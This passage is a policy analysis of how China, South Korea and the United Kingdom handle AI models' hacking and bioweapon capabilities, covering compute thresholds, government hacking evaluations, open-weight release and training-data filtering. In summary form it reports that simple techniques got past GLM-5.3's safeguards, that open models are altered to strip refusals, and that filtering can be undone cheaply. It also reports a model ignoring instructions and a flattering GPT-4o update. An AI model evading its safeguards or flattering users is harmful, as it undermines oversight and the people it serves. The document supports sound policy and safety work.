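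*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from DeepSeek, and *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu, give the figures needed to do the same for real models. The table includes DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, only for historical reference.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated computation (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
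| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (history) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |

DeepSeek V4-Pro falls far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model of its size would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. These figures exclude post-training, but post-training would have had to use more than nine times as much computation as pre-training to make up the difference.

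Most of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters do no arithmetic on a given token, so the formula should not include them all. Including them all would wrongly give 3.2 × 10^26, three times the threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on the counting method, which the 2025 draft of the Korean decree left to later guidance from MSIT.

V4-Pro is good at hacking, though not the best. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it in November 2025. V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, scoring below the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the threshold misses a model that could help a criminal with many separate steps of an attack but would probably get stuck partway through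 a long one.

GLM-5.3 is the more worrying omission. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters in total. Even if we very generously assume that all of them were active and that Zhipu used as many tokens as it did for GLM-5, training the base model would have taken 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just over half the threshold. The real figure is probably several times lower.

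### What the count is good for

Calculating the computing power used to train a model has advantages that no hacking test has. A developer can do it before training starts, from numbers it has to choose anyway. It requires no access to the model and no guesses about how people might misuse it, and two people who do the calculation honestly should get roughly the same answer.

Computation also helps officials judge capability, at least among models of the same age built in the same way. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about four times the computation of V4-Flash, and the larger model does better on knowledge questions and the hardest agent tasks. But South Korea's computing threshold has to remain useful for years and across companies that use different methods.

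CCIA, an American technology trade association, criticised the threshold on those grounds when MSIT consulted on its draft decree. It thinks computation is an increasingly outdated proxy, because efficient and specialised models will reach advanced capabilities with much less of it. It cited DeepSeek-V3, which fell outside the rule although CCIA considered it comparable to models the rule covered. It also complained that the rule would burden American companies more than their Chinese and Korean competitors, and wanted MSIT to assess capabilities instead. CCIA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the table above supports its main point. It conceded that the duties were not onerous and matched what companies already did voluntarily.

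CCIA's fallback position is much weaker. If MSIT kept the threshold, CCIA wanted it to apply only to base models, not to versions fine-tuned from them. That would let through models like GLM-5.3, whose base model was no better than its predecessor's and whose additional hacking ability came entirely from later training. CCIA should not seek an exemption for specialised models when it also worries about them slipping under the threshold.

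### How capability comes apart from training computation

The best-known evidence on efficiency concerns price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or about 47% every quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

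The exact rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that run from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye's own figures range from 7- to 10-fold for games up to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline is also fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and slows over the next two years. The full report behind the estimate, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, none of which tests hacking.

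AISI's cost figures fill some of that gap. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that pace, prices would fall about 15-fold in a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rate. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop in five months. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI used the companies' advertised prices, but hacking doesn't appear to be an exception to the general fall in AI prices.

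Epoch AI measured the price of running a model, which can fall because chips improve, companies compete or investors pay part of the bill. None of those changes how much computation it takes to train a model, so the estimate does not justify dividing MSIT's threshold by 13 every year. The estimate does show that an attacker with a fixed budget can afford many more attempts each year, which training computation does not measure.

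Attempting an attack takes far less computation than training the model. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N operations per token, because it doesn't involve adjusting the parameters. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on "The Last Ones". For V4-Pro, that is about 10^19 FLOP, ignoring the extra work of handling very long texts, or about a millionth of the computation DeepSeek used to train it. AISI put the price of such a run at $1.19. An attacker could therefore make thousands of attempts and stay far below any threshold set for training.

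Using more computing power at run time can partly make up for using less in training. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, although it still trails on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold.

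Distillation further weakens the link between computing power and capability. A developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability without repeating all of its training. A joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding comes from politicians who want tougher measures against Chinese AI, and it is hard to know how much of the progress distillation explains. The technique is ordinary. DeepSeek used a form of it within its own company, training specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and then combining their skills in one model.

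The 6 × N × D formula leaves out the teacher model's computation. South Korea could try to count that computation when one company owns both models. But it could hardly do so when the student model learned from a rival's chatbot, because the student's developer may not know how much computation the rival used.

### What a test shows, and when

AISI's latest result supports using tested capability to decide which models need scrutiny. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers had not planted a route for attackers, so the models had to find their own. A government that knew only how much computation went into GPT-6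 Astra would not have known it could do this.

The result also shows how much testers depend on the developer. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do with a closed model.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, AISI can download them without anyone's permission, but so can everyone else, which means that testing may start too late. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, at least a month after the launch. The timing was better for Kimi K3, because AISI and CAISI (2026) published a preliminary joint assessment on 23 July, before Moonshot AI's planned release of the weights. Even so, AISI intended to run its fuller comparison only once the weights were public.

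Tests can understate what a model can do. AISI says its July results probably do so slightly for open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. It gave each model five attempts at a task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, limits that would not bind a determined criminal. The comparison between models still seems fairly robust, because each open model matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

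It is harder to decide what score should count as dangerous, since different tests give different impressions:

- On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed frontier. On its simulated networks, the gap was almost seven months.
- Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit writing, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That sounds comfortably far behind, yet CAISI found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.
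- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, on an index that Epoch AI compiles.
- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, and that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

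A law based on tested capability would have to set a threshold for results like these. Three successes out of 13 may be enough for a gang that can attack thousands of small companies, but not for one that wants to rob a particular bank.

Who runs the tests also matters. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so officials would want someone else to repeat that comparison. The finding about capability has better support, because CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking.

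### A threshold as a first filter

People who favour a compute threshold can accept nearly all of this. In their view, the threshold only has to produce a list of models short enough for someone to test. It doesn't have to measure danger, and officials can lower it when small models become dangerous.

This is a good reply, because testing needs some filter. Developers publish far more models than AISI could examine, and an institute that waits for a model to become notorious will usually act too late. South Korea could also lower the threshold fairly easily. The Act leaves it to a presidential decree, so the government could change it without a vote in the National Assembly. Even CCIA wanted MSIT to review the threshold periodically if it kept one.

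But the government would have to lower the threshold a long way. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters, but DeepSeek V4-Pro would fall just short unless post-training pushed it over. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover V4-Pro and GLM-5 but not V4-Flash. Each reduction would also bring in more companies whose models are harmless, including more Korean companies, which MSIT is trying to help.

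That burden is tolerable if crossing the threshold first triggers a test rather than a full set of duties. AISI estimates that one attempt at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten would cost about $460. Building the simulated network and employing people who can interpret the results cost far more, but a state pays for most of that only once.

Two changes would still be necessary. First, the filter should also cover small models that turn out to be dangerous. As Article 32 stands, a high score on a hacking test can't bring a small model within it. Second, developers should have to test again after substantial post-training. Otherwise, GLM-5.2 could pass through the filter and score twice as high a couple of months later. With both changes, a computing threshold of around 5 × 10^24 looks like a reasonable way to decide what to test first. A threshold of 10^26, used alone, is too high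 to be much use against hacking.

### One coding assistant in three countries

Suppose a company builds the hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and, meaning no harm, markets it to ordinary programmers as a coding assistant. The model is also excellent at finding flaws in software and turning them into working exploits.

**China.** TC260 recommends, but does not require, that the company test the model for safety, grade its risks and add suitable safeguards. The company could grade the risk as moderate or serious, depending on how it weighs a harmless setting against high intelligence. If the company offers the assistant to the public, China also requires a security assessment, which is mostly about content. TC260 also recommends that the company watch for misuse and trace how people use the system after release.

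Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the nearest real case. The company published the model's hacking scores and voluntarily held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Zhipu then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

In South Korea, Article 32 doesn't apply because 3.6 × 10^25 is below the threshold, and writing software isn't one of the ten areas on the high-impact list. If the company were unsure, it could ask MSIT for a ruling, which under the draft decree would come within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases. One factor in the draft was whether the provider intended the AI for a listed area, and a coding assistant's provider would truthfully answer no. The company would have to tell customers that they were using generative AI, and under the draft it could do so in the terms of use.

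After release, Article 32 would not require the company to monitor for intrusions or report them. If the company had trained the same model on 45 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the training computation would have totalled 1.08 × 10^26 operations. Article 32 would then apply if the model met the other two conditions, even if the additional text had not made it any better at hacking.

In the United Kingdom, no law requires the company to do anything about the model's hacking ability before release. If the company lets AISI test the model, AISI will probably discover how good it is at exploits, but the company can refuse and launch the assistant anyway. After release, AISI can examine whatever is publicly available, and the government can warn businesses to prepare.

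| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Recommended tests, grading and safeguards; a compulsory assessment, mostly about content, if the public can use it | Recommended monitoring and tracing of use |
| South Korea | Notice that the product uses generative AI | No duty specific to hacking while the model stays below the threshold |
| United Kingdom | A test by AISI if the company agrees | No duty specific to hacking; AISI can test what is publicly available |

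None of the three systems clearly requires the company to find out, before selling its assistant, whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. The UK is the most likely to find out, but only if the company is willing to cooperate. China at least advises the company in writing to check. South Korea's binding rule does not apply because the model is too small.

### Data that would settle it

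Most of the disagreement is about facts that someone already knows. AISI and CAISI have hacking scores for many open and closed models. Developers of closed models know how much computation they used, but outsiders can't work out the total for Opus 4.5 as they can for V4-Pro, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or how much text it was trained on. If developers gave the institutes those totals in confidence, including post-training and any teacher models, the institutes could plot computation against hacking scores for every major model of the past two years.

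If models trained with more computation scored higher than others of the same age, and the computation needed for a given score fell at a predictable rate, MSIT could lower its threshold on a schedule and miss very few models that needed scrutiny. If scores mostly jumped after post-training, as they did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, no threshold would work for long, and governments would have to rely on tests.

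The institutes should also check their tests. They could take ten models they have already evaluated and give a skilled team a month with each, including permission to fine-tune it. If the models ranked in the same order as before, a quick test would be good enough to decide which models need more attention, but not if a model from the bottom of the list ended up near the top.

TC260 could run a similar check on its own scheme by asking graders to rate the same models on setting, intelligence and scale without seeing the hacking scores, then comparing the ratings with those scores. These checks would have to be done separately for biology, where computing power may relate to danger quite differently. AISI warns that its July comparison covers only hacking, and it has published nothing similar on how far open models trail closed ones in helping a novice grow a virus.

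## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of models anyone can download

Since 2024 TC260 has asked developers to leave information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. If this works, it should suit Chinese companies especially well, because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI usually publish their models' weights and can't monitor how people use them afterwards. Their choices about training data also matter outside China. CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026.

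### What a developer gives up with the weights

Developers have five main ways to guard against extreme misuse, according to *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research group GovAI. Most of them stop working once a model's weights are public.

| Practice | What it does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Leaves dangerous knowledge out of the model | Still works, until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
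| Post-training techniques, such as trained refusal | Make the model decline dangerous requests | People who have the weights can often undo them |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer notice misuse | Ends at download |
| Access control | Keeps risky customers away from the model | Ends at download |
| Evaluations before release | Inform the decision to release | Can't reverse a release |

A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a closed model, but not copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model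 that people were downloading more than three million times a month. People have also published thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable the safeguards, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection even against people who couldn't remove the safeguards themselves.

It is also hard to decide who should answer for harm caused by an open model, because one company may train it, a second may modify it in another country and a third may put it online. South Korea's MSIT faced this problem when it drafted a rule that would make anyone who substantially modifies a model responsible for everything.

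### What TC260 says about open models

Version 2.0 of the Framework, from September 2025, was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. Geopolitechs lists lightweight open-source models, which lowered the barriers to entry, among the developments that prompted the revision. TC260 worried that a flaw in an open model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models".

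TC260's remedy for the misuse of open models was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, though they think it significant that TC260 acknowledged the misuse at all. They are right about the remedy, because assessing flaws helps a bank that has built its customer service on a faulty model but does nothing about a criminal whose malicious model works as he intends.

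In version 3.0, TC260 describes the problem more exactly, saying that other people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. But in the same entry it criticises closed models at greater length, saying that their makers design the safety mechanisms alone, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them.

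Where weapons are concerned, a model that fails to refuse a dangerous request is much worse than one that refuses without a clear explanation. The first may help someone poison people, while the second merely annoys a chemist. For most other purposes, it is fair to treat the two complaints as comparable. A hospital, for example, may well prefer a model it can inspect to one whose refusals it can't explain.

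### A model that never learned

Excluding dangerous material from training data is attractive because switching off a model's safeguards can't reveal knowledge the model never learned. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats.

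Their software searched each document for terms from a long list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed about 8% of the main training collection, including many harmless texts. In a less strict version, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

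The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related subjects, such as virology techniques, to avoid working with real weapons information. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder of two question formats. The researchers saw no loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models' scores on a multiple-choice test rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of further training. But the models were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

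The defence failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because the filtered models used it well. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such a passage.

Excluding weapons knowledge from a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using knowledge it looks up while answering. Data exclusion therefore leaves open a risk that TC260 raises in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

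In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought the weakness would matter little, because a person who can find the right document can also read it without help. O'Brien (2026) changed position in a forum post written that autumn. O'Brien knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An agent that reads a paper, plans the work and corrects the mistakes does far more than a search engine, even on a subject missing from its training data. O'Brien now worries that the 2025 study painted "a too rosy picture", and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when it isn't.

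### Better filters and cheap repairs

Research since then has been encouraging about how well filtering works and discouraging about how long it lasts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is promising, but DeepSeek V4-Pro has almost 900 times as many parameters as their largest model.

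Filtering also seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. In a 2025 study, Anthropic scored documents for harmfulness, removed the most harmful and found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. But Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the method, which companies rarely publish, matter a good deal.

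The discouraging results concern how easily further training can restore the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, with models of up to about a billion parameters. Their largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after further training on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book. A stronger defence, which periodically pushed the model away from medical text during its original training, raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, or 20 books. The improvement grew with the size of the model, but 20 books is still only about 0.01% of the text on which such a model trains. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

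These figures look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper, while O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a model answers questions. A model can probably learn a subject's style and vocabulary long before it can answer questions about that subject.

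AISI researchers took part in a study of protein models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to three billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly changed on other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. However, someone with the missing sequences could restore the largest model's performance for about $80 of computing time.

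Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given suitable data. That claim is slightly too strong, because the attack they priced didn't fully reverse the safeguard. But even several times that sum would be a trivial obstacle.

Getting the data may be a larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of papers that, together with its accompanying tests, had cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker who wanted real weapons information would have to find it, recognise what was useful and prepare it for training, which takes some of the expertise they hoped to get from the model. Filtering should therefore stop people who are impulsive or ignorant, and it adds little to developers' costs, but it is a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

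### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons fits this description. A model can learn to write letters, summarise contracts and explain photosynthesis without reading any papers on how a dangerous virus spreads between mammals.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. To find a flaw, a model has to understand a program well enough to notice where it does something its author didn't intend, as programmers do whenever they fix a bug. A manual that explains how to check the length of an input also explains what can go wrong without the check. A developer could delete every article about exploits from the training data and still produce a model that can work out many of them from what it learned about ordinary code.

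GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability came from post-training, so filtering the text used in the first stage of training would not have prevented it.

Nobody has settled the question by experiment. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which the value of filtering is still unknown, because attack and defence are so closely linked. O'Brien thinks it is plausibly difficult to remove offensive knowledge without making a model worse at ordinary software engineering, but had expected the same difficulty with biology.

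Moonshot says it filtered the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to keep dangerous knowledge out, and Reuters reported that the company had curbed the model's hacking ability. O'Brien finds the results on Moonshot's private tests "pretty weak". If that is right, the model is still good at hacking despite the Reuters report.

### A lead of four to seven months

If developers can't filter out hacking skill, governments need to know how soon it will reach models anyone can download. AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, finding that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

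The lower end of the range comes from 70 narrow tasks, which AISI chose to allow comparison with older results. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at all four levels, so its score wasn't just due to the easy tasks.

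The upper end of the range comes from simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it. Each model made ten attempts. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

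Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, puts open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the spring, CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but that figure covers general ability.

AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open models have at least started to follow. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has since released, completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, at the upper end of AISI's range, so the closed models' lead may have stopped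 shrinking.

If a government restricts only closed models, for example by making their developers block requests for exploits, it stops attackers from using the best models. But within four to seven months, attackers can download an equally capable model without the restriction. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best closed models will by then handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so defenders with access to them keep an advantage.

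Restricting closed models therefore delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Huawei's security chief gave an average repair time of 43 days, so four months is enough for almost three rounds of repairs. The delay is wasted if the restriction also keeps defenders from using the closed models, or if an organisation such as a hospital never updates its software.

The argument doesn't apply to biology. People have no equivalent of a software update, and developing, testing and distributing a vaccine normally takes far longer than seven months. A government worried about pathogens should care more about whether developers release downloadable models with the dangerous ability at all than about how long the gap is.

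### How well Chinese open models refuse

Safeguards on an open model can still stop a casual user, so it matters how well they work before anyone tampers with them. In AISI's July tests, they did little to hinder the work. V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but it did not keep refusing. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that the model would help an agent develop exploits. TechInformed reports that AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

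Those tests of Chinese products were British and American, and some people who cite them want more than better safeguards. A commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the safeguards of Chinese models consistently weak and urges the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". But a Chinese state-affiliated think tank had also found most coding models poorly protected against misuse for cyberattacks.

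Chinese companies can make a model refuse when they want to. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot evidently concentrated on the refusals it could be penalized for omitting. Similar effort on dangerous requests wouldn't make an open model's refusals permanent, but it would at least stop people who ask for an exploit and give up when the model refuses.

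### The case for openness

The strongest reason to publish weights is that it gives users independence. A health ministry in a country with no AI laboratory can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to local needs and keep patients' records in the country. AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw the model once an organisation relies on it. Independence matters to China as well. In version 3.0, TC260 complains of countries that use export controls to cut off chips, software and services, and a government could also cut off access to a closed foreign model.

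Open models benefit researchers, who can study how they work internally. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, and AISI's transparency team relies on open weights. *Deep Ignorance* also came with models for others to examine.

Defenders also have an interest in open models. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which organisations may use their best models to work on exploits, and a small security firm in Jakarta may not be approved. With an open model, the firm can search its clients' software for flaws at very little cost.

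In biology, though, hardly any of these benefits depend on dangerous knowledge. The health ministry loses nothing if its model knows little about making viruses more contagious, and most researchers can study a filtered model just as well. Some virologists would lose a useful tool, but a developer could give them a fuller version under supervision. A company that publishes weights should therefore have to explain why it left such knowledge in.

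No such compromise exists for hacking, because the firm in Jakarta wants the same ability that a thief wants. The best substitute is delay. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and can change its plans before publishing the weights. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, only about a third of that 43-day average repair time. A delay of two or three months would have given defenders a fairer chance to make repairs, though Zhipu would have lost some customers.

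*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also looks for a middle path and urges developers to build safeguards into the model itself. It highlights TAR, a technique meant to make safeguards resist tampering, as promising. O'Brien and colleagues had already left TAR out of their comparison because earlier tests found that it struggled against retraining and damaged the model's other abilities. Developers should fund this research, but they can't yet rely on it when deciding what to publish.

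### Experiments that would settle it

For biology, a developer could train two large models that differ only in whether their training data included the dangerous material, and give both to AISI in confidence. A skilled team would get a month and a fixed budget to retrain the filtered model. Novices would then attempt a safe stand-in task with one of the models or with only the internet, much as in AISI's earlier trial. Both models would have web search. If people using the retrained model still did no better than the internet group, TC260's trust in data exclusion would be justified. If they did as well as people using the unfiltered model, data exclusion would offer little real protection.

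Testers could answer the question about hacking with the same pair of models, this time leaving security material out of one. If the filtered model were much worse at exploitation but almost as good at everyday programming, that would prove the pessimists wrong. Moonshot could supply a first estimate now by publishing what it removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and how the model compares with an unfiltered version.

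The length of the delay is easier to measure. AISI only has to repeat its July comparison every few months, with biology included, and report whether open models catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they did with Opus 4.6.

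## What each state can compel, and from whom

TC260 can advise a developer to leave weapons knowledge out of a model, but its Framework gives no one the power to require this. CAC can suspend a chatbot under separate Chinese rules that bind AI companies. South Korea's ministry can investigate and issue orders backed by small fines, while the British institute can only make requests.

### China examines chatbots before launch, mostly for content

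China's main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires the provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. That covers practically every popular chatbot. Under Article 19, officials can inspect a service, and the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Article 21 lets officials suspend the service if the provider won't correct a violation or the violation is serious.

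These are strong powers. CAC could use Article 19 to find out whether Zhipu or Moonshot excluded data on pathogens, which TC260 has recommended since 2024.

The tests that providers have to run do not focus on weapons or cyberattacks. TC260 set out the tests in a technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials rely on it when they decide on filings, so companies treat it as compulsory. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and the second is discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical advice.

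None of the groups covers helping someone grow a pathogen or break into a computer. The first group includes promoting terrorism and violence, so a crude request for a bomb recipe might count. A general passage in the 2024 document also told providers to watch for people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This warning came early for a technical standard, but the document didn't include a test for either danger.

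The pass marks would be too low for weapons anyway. The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. That is tolerable for political insults, but if a model answered a random 5% of dangerous questions, someone who asked twenty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

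The Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Large developers of open-weight models usually also run a public chatbot, so they still have to file. But officials examine the hosted service, which includes the company's filters, while anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill the gap. Its new article on AI commits the government to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for network operators whose security failures have especially serious consequences, such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. A power company that neglected its defences could face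 that fine, but the law doesn't clearly penalise the developer whose model did the hacking.

In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI abuse, CAC dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including face-swapping tools and services that had skipped the required filing. Labelling rules that took effect that September created another offence that is easy to spot. No rule requires companies to test their AI for weapons or hacking knowledge, so CAC can't readily punish a company for failing such a test. Its cases will probably continue to concern content, labels and missing filings until the standard changes.

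That change would be fairly simple because China already has the checkpoint, the officials and the power to refuse. TC260 would have to write a set of questions about pathogens and exploits, keep it secret, and set a much higher pass mark.

### South Korea can investigate, but the fines are tiny

MSIT's enforcement powers come from Article 40 of the AI Basic Act. If the ministry finds or suspects a breach of the duties on labelling, safety or high-impact AI, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

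The maximum fine in South Korea is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Article 43 allows it for not telling users in advance that they are dealing with AI, not appointing a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. It does not allow a fine for skipping the safety work that Article 32 requires for the largest models. A company that never assessed whether its model could help a terrorist could therefore be fined for that only after the ministry ordered it to comply and it refused.

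The fine matters little to the companies Article 32 is meant for. If a developer rented chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, at $2 an hour per chip, reaching the threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. The maximum fine is roughly one seven-thousandth of that. Newer chips would lower the cost of training, but not by enough to make the fine a deterrent.

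Companies have other reasons to obey. A public order from the ministry would embarrass a firm that sells to Korean banks, and a Korean developer that ignored one could miss out on government contracts. These pressures are weaker on a foreign company with few Korean customers.

It also isn't clear how far an order could go. If a company has failed to do a risk assessment, the obvious correction is to do one. The ministry might argue that the company must withdraw a dangerous model until it has done the assessment, but Article 40 doesn't specifically mention withdrawal, and the company would have good grounds to contest such an order.

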